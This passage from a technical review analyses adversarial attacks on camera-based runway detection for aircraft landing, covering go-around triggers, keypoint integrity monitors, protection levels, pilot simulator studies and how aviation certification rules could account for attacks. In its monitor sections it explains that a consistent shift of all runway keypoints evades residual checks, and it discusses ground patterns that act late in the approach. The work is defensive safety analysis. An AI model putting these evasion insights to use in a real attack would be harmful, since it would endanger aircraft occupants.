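The stop-sign results are less reassuring for aircraft than they seem because they mostly concern attacks that hide objects from the detector. A tracker can use its memory of earlier frames to fill in missed detections, but that memory doesn't protect against a steady shift in the runway's apparent position. The two drone studies are closer to this case because false measurements steered the vehicle.

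The critical images also come later in a landing than when a car approaches a stop sign. A car must detect the sign before it reaches its braking distance, while the sign is still small in the image. In a landing, the last seconds matter most. A pattern on the ground looks largest then, but there is little time left for it to move the aircraft.

The view from an aircraft on approach is more predictable than the view from a car. Airliners descend to a given runway along nearly the same line at similar speeds, while a car's view depends on traffic, its lane and its own braking. Even if an attack pushes an aircraft off course, its view stays similar for most of the approach. A sideways displacement of 10 m changes the viewing angle by only 0.6 degrees at 1,000 m from the threshold and by 2 degrees at 280 m. A ground pattern designed without closed-loop simulation might therefore remain more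 effective in the closed loop than the shapes in *ADV3D* did.

Flying a straight path may make the aircraft less vulnerable to attack. Boloor and colleagues found that lines painted on the road disrupted the simulated car most when it had to turn right, and much less when it had to drive straight. They suggest that the network partly confused the lines with a kerb or barrier of the kind that appeared on left turns. That confusion has no obvious equivalent on final approach, so the result is only weak evidence that straight flight is safer.

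The runway is also the only object the landing system has to find. A car's software must handle pedestrians, signs, lanes and other vehicles, and an error about any of them can cause harm. A landing system has fewer ways to fail, and it is given the runway's true shape and location in advance. But an aircraft guided mainly by camera has no second visual target it can use to correct a false runway position, whereas a car that misses a stop sign can still follow the lane markings.

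Finally, a car whose camera is no longer reliable can usually stop, as can a taxiing aircraft. Braking at 6 m/s² from 30 mph, the car stops in just over 2 seconds, in which time an airliner covers 140 m of the approach. The airliner's equivalent of stopping is a go-around, which remains possible until very late in the landing, but the system or the pilots need a reason to start one, such as the runway disappearing from the images. A runway that appears 10 m to the left of its true position may not prompt a go-around.

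## What do go-arounds, monitors and pilots change?

An attacked approach can end in at least three ways: a normal landing, a go-around, or an unsafe landing that nobody flagged. A per-frame score cannot distinguish these outcomes and may even rank them in the wrong order. The table compares three simplified attacks on an airliner's approach to a 45 m wide runway. The runway counts as detected when the IoU is above 0.5.

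| Effect on the images | Detection rate | Likely ending |
|---|---|---|
| The network misses the runway in every image | 0% | Go-around |
| The network misses the runway in every other image | 50% | Normal landing |
| The runway appears 14 m to one side in every image | 100% | Landing near the runway edge |

The first attack lowers the detection rate most, but the loss of guidance is obvious and the aircraft can climb away. In the second, the filter bridges the gaps between detections. The third leaves the IoU at 0.53, so it doesn't lower the detection rate, but the autopilot follows the false position and the outer wheel touches down about 18 m from the centreline, 4.5 m from the runway's edge. That is inside EASA's 21 m limit but leaves little room for drift during the ground roll.

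A simulation can distinguish these outcomes only if it includes the rules that start a go-around. If the simulated aircraft flew on without guidance, the first attack would appear to cause a crash.

### What starts a go-around

Pilots and automatic systems have several reasons to break off a landing, but a steady sideways bias sets off few of them.

| Trigger | Response to a steady sideways bias in the camera's position |
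|---|---|
| Lost guidance: the camera system gives no position for too long | None, because positions keep arriving |
| Excess deviation: the aircraft strays too far from the planned path | None, if the alert relies on the same camera |
| Unstable approach: the speed, descent rate or engine power is wrong | Usually none, because the aircraft flies smoothly |
| Disagreement between sensors | An alert, if the bias exceeds their normal disagreement |
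| The pilots' view of the runway | A correction or go-around, if the pilots notice the offset |

The Flight Safety Foundation's (2000) criteria require an ILS approach to stay within one dot of the glide path and the centreline. A dot is a mark on the cockpit's deviation display. If that display took its position from the camera, it would show only the estimated deviation, which the autopilot steers to zero. An aircraft 14 m off the centreline could therefore appear to be exactly on it.

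The same criteria call for an immediate go-around if an approach becomes unstable below 1,000 feet in cloud or poor visibility, or below 500 feet in clear conditions. *Regulatory guidance for stabilised approach criteria*, from Australia's transport accident investigator (ATSB), gives the same heights as examples and states that each operator should set its own policy on mandatory go-arounds. Such rules catch rough or rushed flying. In the teaching model of sideways control, a 14 m bias moves the aircraft sideways at 1.4 m/s at most, which changes an airliner's direction of travel by about 1 degree.

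Comparing the camera with another sensor is a better test, but the alert has to allow for ordinary errors in both. Suppose the camera is typically off to the side by 1 m and satellite navigation by 2 m. The two would typically differ by 2.2 m, and an alert set at five times that value to avoid false alarms would miss an 11 m bias.

Crews also sometimes continue an approach when the rules call for a go-around. A simulation in which every trigger leads to a go-around therefore makes the landing system look safer than it is.

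### Why the trigger's height matters

An airliner has about 80 seconds of descent left at 1,000 feet, about 40 at 500 feet, and less than 20 at 200 feet. The crew needs part of that time to react and stop the descent.

*A View from the Cockpit*, a 2020 flight-simulator study of 30 airline pilots by Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues, indicates how much height an aircraft loses in a go-around. In one test, a false terrain alarm sounded at 450 to 500 feet. The 20 pilots who went around descended to 404 feet on average, so they typically lost 50 to 100 feet (15 to 30 m) before climbing. If an alarm sounded 280 m before the threshold, where an airliner is 31 m above the ground, some of these aircraft might touch the ground. A brief touch on the runway may do no harm, but the attack could already have moved the aircraft to one side of the runway. A study should therefore record the aircraft's sideways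 position at its lowest point, as well as its height.

An early check can also miss an attack that works only at close range. An airliner passes 500 feet about 2,600 m before the threshold, where an object 5 m across covers less than 2 pixels in the LARD 2.0 camera. The approach could be stable at that point because a pattern on the ground has not yet affected it.

### The cost of repeated go-arounds

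A single go-around is a safe outcome, but repeated ones are harmful. According to figures that Smith and colleagues collected, a missed approach in a Boeing 737-800 uses 127 kg more fuel than a successful one, and the second approach uses another 230 kg. Three go-arounds would therefore burn more than a tonne of extra fuel. If the aircraft then has to divert to another airport, the airline pays an estimated £10,000 to £80,000.

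Fuel also limits the crew's choices. Some of the pilots pointed out that an aircraft low on fuel might have enough for only one more approach. During a go-around, the crew has to climb away, talk to air traffic control, find out what went wrong and prepare another landing, often with a different guidance system.

Go-arounds also delay other aircraft. On a runway that handles 30 approaches an hour, landings fall to 15 an hour if every aircraft needs two attempts. An attack pattern left on the ground could affect each camera-guided aircraft that follows, pushing the go-around rate far above the 5% that EASA allows a landing system to cause below 500 feet. An attack study should therefore report the number of go-arounds per completed landing and how many aircraft had to divert.

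### Checking keypoints against one another

Residual-based integrity monitoring is a way to catch false positions that would not otherwise cause a go-around. It comes from satellite navigation, where a receiver can use more satellites than it needs and check whether their signals agree. Valentin and colleagues at Stanford adapted it to runway keypoints in 2025. For each image, the monitor works as follows:

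1. Compute the pose that best fits all the keypoints.
2. Calculate where a camera in that pose would see each keypoint.
3. Subtract this from the network's prediction. The differences are the residuals.
4. Divide each residual by the network's own estimate of its typical error, then square the results and add them up.
5. Reject the pose if the total is too large.

In symbols, the total is

$$q = \sum_k \left(\frac{r_{x,k}^2}{\sigma_{x,k}^2} + \frac{r_{y,k}^2}{\sigma_{y,k}^2}\right)$$

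where $r_{x,k}$ and $r_{y,k}$ are the horizontal and vertical residuals of keypoint $k$, and $\sigma_{x,k}$ and $\sigma_{y,k}$ are the network's error estimates. Four corners give eight image coordinates, and a pose has six unknowns, which leaves two spare measurements for the check. If the errors are random and the estimates are right, the chance that $q$ exceeds a limit $c$ is then $e^{-c/2}$. A limit of 23 gives one false alarm in about 100,000 images, or one in 83 minutes of approach at 20 images per second.

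The team tested the monitor on LARD images. It first confirmed that $q$ followed the expected distribution for the network's ordinary predictions. It then recalculated $q$ as if the network had placed the far end of the runway 184 m too close, a mistake the team had seen the network make. The two sets of $q$ values were clearly separate, because no aircraft position makes the known runway look that much shorter. However, 184 m is a large error, and the team did not report how small an error the monitor could catch. It also did not test the monitor against an attack.

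The monitor also depends on the network's error estimates. If these estimates are twice as large as they should be, $q$ falls to a quarter of its proper value, and faults twice as large can go undetected. If they are too small, the monitor raises so many false alarms that the system may become unusable.

### How large could an undetected error be?

A position can pass the test and still be wrong. *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues, August 2026), from Stanford and Airbus's Acubed, calculates how large the error could be. A protection level is a bound on the position error that also covers faults the monitor has missed. The team set the allowed probability of the true error exceeding this bound undetected at 1 in 100,000.

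The system compares the protection level with an alert limit, the largest error the landing can tolerate. If the protection level is higher, the system declares the camera-based position estimate unavailable, even if the estimate is right. The aircraft must then rely on other instruments or go around.

For each direction, the protection level is

$$\text{PL} = g\,\lambda + k\,\sigma$$

The first term covers a faulty keypoint, where $g$ is the position error that the worst possible fault causes per unit of residual it adds, and $\lambda$ is the largest residual that the monitor might miss. The second term covers ordinary noise, where $\sigma$ is the typical position error and $k$ sets the safety margin. With the team's settings and four corners, $\lambda$ is about 7 and $k$ is about 4.6.

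The team applied this to a simulated runway 3 km long and 50 m wide, with a typical error of 1 pixel in each keypoint coordinate. At 1 km from the threshold, the bound along the runway was over 400 m with 4 keypoints, about 32 m with 20 and under 26 m with 30. Most of the improvement came from checking more measurements against one another, since 20 keypoints leave 34 spare measurements and 4 keypoints leave two. Averaging out the noise over five times as many keypoints would alone have reduced the bound by a factor of only about 2.2.

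The simulated camera was 150 m above the ground, roughly twice as high as an airliner would be at that distance on a 3-degree path. From the normal height, the runway would appear closer to edge-on, and the bounds could be looser.

For staying on the runway, the sideways bound matters more. The team calculated it for four corners on a 3-degree approach, with and without orientation from another source such as inertial sensors:

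| Protection level about 2 km from the runway | Camera estimates orientation | Orientation already known |
|---|---|---|
| Along the runway | over 700 m | under 140 m |
| Across the runway | 24 to 52 m | about 2.5 m |
| Height | 24 to 52 m | about 6 m |

The edge of this runway is 25 m from its centreline. With only the four corners, the system could barely confirm that the aircraft was lined up with the runway, but with a known orientation it could confirm this to within a few metres.

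These figures assume that each keypoint is faulty in one image out of 10,000, independently of the others. Bruvik and colleagues note that nobody has measured this rate for neural networks. Under their assumptions, the four-corner monitor can miss about 1 in 80 faults and still meet its overall limit, because faults are so rare. An attack that caused a fault in every image could raise the risk for each image from 1 in 100,000 to as much as 1 in 80.

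### Errors shared by all the keypoints

The monitor needs enough correct keypoints to detect the wrong ones. Determining the six unknowns of a pose takes three keypoints, so with four corners the calculation can allow for only one faulty corner. The monitor may still detect some errors in two corners, such as the misplaced far end of the runway, but it cannot guarantee detecting them all. Bruvik and colleagues also used more keypoints to calculate protection levels that allow for two simultaneous faults.

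If every keypoint may be wrong, the bound is infinite, because an error shared by all of them can be arbitrarily large without leaving a residual. Extra keypoints from the same image don't solve this, because the same cause can move them all.

Catching such an error takes a sensor that doesn't use the image. A radio altimeter can check height, and the ILS or satellite navigation can check sideways position. Inertial sensors can help only briefly, because their errors build up. Klushyn and colleagues likewise list checks at the level of the whole navigation system as one safeguard that could catch conditions the network has not learned to handle.

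The aircraft may have no independent check on its camera when it most needs one. Theau and Ducoffe describe camera-based landing as a backup for when satellite navigation or the ILS is degraded or unavailable, and in that case neither can be used to detect a false camera position. Detection has theoretical limits even with a full set of sensors. Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic (2022) proved in *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems* that under certain conditions some harmful errors can escape any anomaly detector.

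### Monitors that examine the image

Other monitors look for signs that the network is working outside the conditions it can handle. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) combined three of them for a YOLO runway detector. One used other sensors to check whether the aircraft was within the part of the approach the system was designed for. Another compared simple image properties, such as brightness and the amount of edges, with those of the training images. The third checked whether the network's internal values resembled those from earlier correct detections.

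The detector made errors on 20% of 2,212 synthetic images. Together, the three monitors rejected about half of the images with errors, but they also rejected images that the detector had handled correctly, amounting to 31% of the test set. Some of these lay outside the intended approach, so the position check followed its own rules in rejecting them. The team still concluded that the monitors reject too many good images for safety-critical use.

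These are also per-frame scores. The monitors rejected 41% of the images in total, but the effect on a landing depends on whether the rejections are scattered or consecutive, as with the run-time guard in the taxiing model. Catching half of the bad images might therefore stop an attack or barely affect it.

Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, broke down the internal values of a different network into 512 recurring features. They separated the features that follow the runway's geometry from those that reflect haze, colour or lighting. Their monitor uses 34 of these features to assess whether the network has found enough of the runway to be trusted. On an artificial test set, it ranked a randomly chosen unsuitable image as more suspect than a suitable one 96% of the time. Such a monitor might detect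 a problem that leaves the keypoints consistent with one another, but neither team tested an attack.

False alarms can also lead pilots to switch a monitor off. In the terrain-alarm test by Smith and colleagues, 20 of the 30 pilots went around on their first approach. When the alarm sounded again on the second approach, 11 of the 20 turned the warning system off and eight landed with the alarm sounding. The remaining pilot went around again and turned the system off on the third approach.

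### Thirty pilots and a false glide path

In another test from the same study, the pilots received false vertical guidance from the ILS. All 30 were qualified to fly the Airbus A320 or had recently moved from it to a larger Airbus. They used a desktop simulator that ran X-Plane with a model of the similar A330. Each pilot flew alone, while the experimenter pressed buttons on request and acted as air traffic control. After a practice flight, every pilot completed three flights with false signals or alarms, in the same order, with a short interview after each.

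The false glide path led to a point about 2 km farther along the runway than the real one, so an aircraft that followed it was 107 m too high. No alarm sounded. On the first approach, 26 of the 30 pilots went around, and the other four saw that they were too high, corrected by eye and landed. Three of the 26 went around a second time and landed on their third approach.

The go-arounds began at an average height of 930 feet, about 80 seconds before touchdown at a normal rate of descent. The cloud base was at about 1,000 feet, so many pilots probably noticed the problem soon after they could see the runway. Many said everything had seemed fine until they saw the lights beside the runway that show whether an aircraft is too high or too low. If the cloud had been lower, they would have seen those lights later.

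The heights also varied much more than in the terrain-alarm test, with a standard deviation of 236 feet compared with 51. Pilots responded quickly and fairly uniformly to a clear alarm, but when they received false guidance without one, each had to work out what was wrong. This is a good reason to use monitors, provided that their alarms are rare enough for pilots to believe them.

For their next approach, nine of the 26 pilots switched to satellite navigation, eight used only the sideways guidance of the ILS, six flew by eye, two asked for radar guidance from the ground and one used a radio beacon. In the interviews, 25 of the 26 said they would not trust the false glide path later in the flight. Of all 30 pilots, 19 felt it had made the aircraft less safe, and 28 said they would have responded the same way in a real aircraft.

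The results are encouraging, but the pilots knew the study was about cyber security, so they may have been unusually suspicious. They also had no second pilot, who might have noticed the problem sooner. Only four felt the simulator had not limited them at all.

An error in camera guidance could be much harder to see. At 2,000 m from the aiming point, flying 107 m too high doubles the approach angle from 3 degrees to 6, while a 5 m height error changes it by only 0.14 degrees. The lights beside the runway also don't show sideways errors. If a pattern on the ground took effect only in the last kilometre, the pilots would have about 20 seconds before touchdown instead of 80. The false glide path also kept the aircraft too high, which left the pilots plenty of room to climb away.

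The pilots in the study had other ways to land. But an aircraft may be using camera guidance because the ILS or satellite navigation is not working, which would rule out the approaches that 17 of the 26 pilots chose next. Some pilots said they had encountered faulty glide paths in their normal work, but few airline pilots have experience of how a camera-based system fails.

When an aircraft has no pilot on board, a remote operator could still order a go-around, but an operator who watches the same camera feed has no independent view if the attack has changed the image data. A separate camera would help against that kind of attack, but both cameras would still capture an attack pattern on the ground. The decision to go around would then depend on the aircraft's other sensors and on monitors whose performance against attacks is still largely untested.

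## How can an attack be judged when nobody knows how likely it is?

Aviation safety rules weigh the harm from an event against how often it happens. Engineers can use years of records to estimate how often a sensor fails or a strong gust blows, but they have no such record for attacks. *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026), from the US Congress's audit office (GAO), notes that there have been no reports of successful cyberattacks on an aircraft's electronic systems (avionics).

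This doesn't show that attacks will stay rare. The rule of three works only if every landing has the same, independent risk, but an attacker chooses when to start and may target many flights once a method works. The attacker can also wait for the light and wind in which the landing system performs worst.

### Difficulty in place of frequency

Security assessors often rate how hard an attack would be instead of how often it happens. EASA's *AMC 20-42 Airworthiness information security risk assessment* (2020) describes risk as a combination of how severe the harm would be and how difficult the attack is. The US Federal Aviation Administration has proposed a similar rule for airliners, *Equipment, Systems, and Network Information Security Protection* (2024), under which manufacturers would assess how likely someone is to exploit each weakness.

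Difficulty ratings help rank threats, but they can go out of date as soon as someone publishes an easier method. EASA therefore expects manufacturers to assess threats that their earlier analysis did not foresee. A difficulty rating is also not a probability, so it cannot be compared with a landing limit of one in a million.

Another option is to assume that the attack happens and calculate how often it would cause an unsafe landing without an alarm. EASA already treats some satellite navigation errors this way.

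### The limit-case rule

In satellite landing guidance, a faulty satellite or a faulty receiver at the airport's correction station can make the computed position wrong. Monitors look for these faults, but they can miss small ones. For every possible error size $E$, EASA requires

$$P_{\text{md}}(E) \times P(\text{outside} \mid E) < 10^{-5}$$

Here $P_{\text{md}}(E)$ is the missed detection probability, the chance that the monitor fails to flag an error of size $E$. The second factor is the chance that an aircraft with that error lands outside the safe box defined by the touchdown limits. The error stays constant while wind, weight and other conditions vary as usual.

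A manufacturer may rely on the monitor's ability to detect the fault, but not on the fault being rare. Bruvik and colleagues' protection levels, however, depend on the fault being rare.

The inequality must also hold at each error size separately, so good results for small errors cannot make up for bad results at other sizes. Medium-sized errors are often critical, because small errors do little harm and monitors catch most large ones.

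EASA illustrates the rule with the hypothetical aeroplane described earlier, which touches down on average 1,500 feet beyond the threshold, with a standard deviation of 220 feet. A landing is too short if the aeroplane touches down less than 200 feet beyond the threshold. Without an error, that limit is 5.9 standard deviations (1,300/220) below the mean.

On a 3-degree path, a height error of about 8 m would move the mean touchdown point 500 feet closer to the threshold. The limit would then be 800/220, or 3.6, standard deviations away, and about 1.4 landings in 10,000 would fall short. Dividing one in 100,000 by this figure gives 7%, so the monitor may miss an error of this size at most 7% of the time.

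The table repeats the calculation for other height errors. The last column gives the highest miss rate that international standards allow for satellite faults, assuming, as in EASA's example, that a 1 m error in the measured distance to a satellite can cause a height error of up to 5 m.

| Height error | Touchdown moves by | Chance of landing short | Highest miss rate under the rule | Highest miss rate for satellite faults |
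|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 0 ft | 1.7 in a billion | no limit | no limit |
| 4 m | 250 ft | 9 in 10 million | no limit | 74% |
| 6 m | 376 ft | 1.3 in 100,000 | 76% | 7% |
| 8 m | 500 ft | 1.4 in 10,000 | 7% | 0.7% |
| 10 m | 626 ft | 1.1 in 1,000 | 0.9% | 0.06% |
| 12 m | 751 ft | 6.3 in 1,000 | 0.16% | 0.006% |

The hypothetical aeroplane comfortably meets the rule at all these error sizes. For errors below about 5.8 m, it would meet the rule even if the monitor detected none of them.

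The direction of the error also matters. An 8 m height error in the opposite direction moves the touchdown point 500 feet farther along the runway. The far limit of 3,000 feet is then 4.5 standard deviations away, and about 3 landings in a million touch down beyond it, so the rule would not require a monitor.

### Flying attacked approaches to fill in the rule

EASA wrote the limit-case rule for faults in satellite guidance. Neither EASA nor the attack studies described earlier apply it to attacks on a camera, so the extension below is a proposal with no regulatory standing.

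Closed-loop simulation can supply the landing term, $P(\text{outside} \mid E)$. Researchers would choose an error, apply it in every run, vary the wind and weight at random, and count the landings outside the box. This is practical for large errors because they cause enough misses to count. In the 8 m example, 100,000 runs would produce about 14 short landings, whereas the same number without an error would almost certainly produce none.

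Researchers could add the error directly to the pose, without drawing images. The result would then apply to any attack that causes that error, including attacks not yet invented. They would still need runs with drawn images to find out which errors a particular attack causes and how those errors change as the aircraft moves off course.

Multiplying separately measured averages can understate the risk. Suppose low sun affects one approach in ten. In low sun, the monitor misses every attack and half the landings end outside the box, while in other light neither problem occurs. The average miss rate is 10% and the average rate of bad landings is 5%, so their product is 0.5%. But 5% of approaches end in an undetected bad landing, because both problems occur only in low sun.

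Counting undetected bad landings directly is therefore safer. An alarm that comes too late for a go-around should count as a missed detection. For each error pattern, showing a rate below one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 runs without an undetected bad landing, by the rule of three, or about three days on a hundred real-time simulators.

The result also shows how much the unknown attack rate matters. If attackers target a share $a$ of approaches and each attacked approach has probability $P$ of an undetected bad landing, the added risk per approach is $aP$. With $P$ at one in 100,000, attackers could target one approach in ten before the added risk reached one in a million, EASA's average limit for landing short. With $P$ at one in 100, they would reach the same risk by targeting only one approach in 10,000. Regulators would still have to decide what attack rate to plan for, but they would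 not need a precise estimate.

The rule covers only unsafe landings, so an attack that set off an alarm on every approach would pass easily, even though it would force repeated go-arounds.

### Errors that change during the approach

The satellite calculation describes each error by its size alone, because the error stays constant. An error from a camera attack may begin late, grow or stop, so its size is not enough to describe it.

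One example is the 10-second, 15 m sideways error from the teaching model of sideways control. This example assumes that normal landings have a sideways standard deviation of 3 m and that the outer wheel is 4 m from the middle of the aircraft. The middle can then be up to 17 m from the centreline before the wheel passes the 21 m limit.

| When the 15 m error ends | Mean offset at touchdown | Chance of passing the 21 m limit | Highest miss rate under the rule |
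|---|---|---|---|
| At touchdown | 9.5 m | 6 in 1,000 | 0.16% |
| 20 seconds before touchdown | 1.3 m | under 1 in 10 million | no limit |

A study of a camera system should therefore treat $E$ as a pattern over time, with a size, direction, starting point and duration. EASA already requires part of this for satellite guidance. In a separate test, manufacturers simulate constant errors and steadily growing ones (ramps) at the largest sizes that could go undetected. The aircraft must still be able to land safely or go around, with all other conditions normal.

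That test exempts errors that are "extremely improbable", so it still depends on frequency. Without a known attack rate, a manufacturer would have no basis for exempting an attack.

### Miss rates against an adversary

The monitor's miss rate is harder to apply to attacks than the landing term. Engineers can measure it by adding random faults, but an attacker can look for the faults the monitor is most likely to miss.

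The residual check on four runway corners, with its alarm limit of 23, shows how large the difference can be. Suppose engineers test it with random, independent errors 15 times the normal size in every corner coordinate. The variance of each coordinate is then 1 + 15², or 226, times its normal value, and the miss rate is

$$1 - e^{-23/(2 \times 226)} \approx 5\%$$

In the 8 m example, a monitor may miss at most 7% of attacks, so one that misses 5% would pass. But it would miss nearly every attack that moved all four corners together to fit a false position, because such an attack leaves no residual. The chance of an undetected short landing would then rise from about 7 in a million to 140 in a million, which is 14 times the allowed chance.

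Researchers should therefore measure the monitor's miss rate using attacks designed to evade it. Even then, the worst attack they find gives only a lower bound on the danger, because a better search might find a worse one.

The rule requires the probability that no alarm comes in time during the whole approach. A per-image miss rate is not enough to calculate this either, because a monitor that misses a fixed ground pattern in one image may keep missing it in later ones.

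The rule becomes even stricter if the attacker can choose the weather, an effect that averaging over all winds would hide. Suppose the hypothetical aeroplane's touchdown spread rises from 220 to 300 feet in the worst permitted wind. Without an attack, about 7 landings in a million would fall short, which is still below one in 100,000. With the 500-foot shift, about 4 in 1,000 would fall short, and the highest permitted miss rate drops from 7% to 0.26%.

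### What current rules ask of the evidence

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, suggests that manufacturers use performance metrics to make a cautious estimate of how often a network fails, then analyse how later processing changes that probability. Closed-loop runs could help with the second step because they include the filter and the guidance law. EASA warns that the estimated errors are averages, and acknowledges that relating probability in machine learning to safety analysis is difficult and needs more work.

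The paper also recommends checking that duplicate systems have uncorrelated errors. Two cameras facing the same ground pattern might fail this check. For the conventional parts of an aircraft system, EASA refers manufacturers to safety-assessment standards from the industry bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, including ARP4754B and ARP4761.

Under the concept paper's three security objectives, manufacturers should identify the risks specific to machine learning, document how they will reduce them, and verify that the protection works. The risks include "evasion" attacks, in which small changes to a network's input cause large changes in its output. EASA states that no protection has proved effective in all cases, and that machine-learning systems may lose their protection faster than standard aviation technology. It therefore wants these systems to fail safely under unforeseen attacks.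 The objectives set no numerical limit on unsafe landings under attack.

EASA's general security guidance, AMC 20-42, is closer to the adversarial test described above because it calls for testing from a potential adversary's perspective where necessary. EASA accepts the EUROCAE standards ED-202A and ED-203A as a way to comply.

A pattern on the ground may fall outside the older security rules, however. The FAA proposal covers "intentional unauthorized electronic interactions", a term that includes malware but excludes physical attacks such as electromagnetic jamming. According to GlobalSpec, the EUROCAE standard ED-202 has the same exclusion. Tampering with the camera's data link would clearly count, but the definition may not cover an attacker who changes only the scene and never touches the aircraft's electronics. EASA's description of evasion attacks is broader and could cover both.

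Many of these requirements are still proposals. The FAA has handled aircraft cybersecurity through special conditions, which are rules for individual designs. Chemical Facility Security News (2026) reported on 1 June that the agency had not yet submitted its final general rule for approval. In its July report, GAO found that the FAA's current and proposed certification processes matched all the key practices it had identified for reducing cybersecurity risks to avionics, but this finding does not show how an attacked aircraft would land.

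EASA has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the EU's AI Act. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) suggests that authorities ask applicants whether their evidence covers abnormal and extreme conditions and how that evidence connects to the safety assessment.

A new draft of the concept paper extends the guidance to advanced automation, including operations with a remote human or no human. EASA (2026) took comments on the draft until 12 August.
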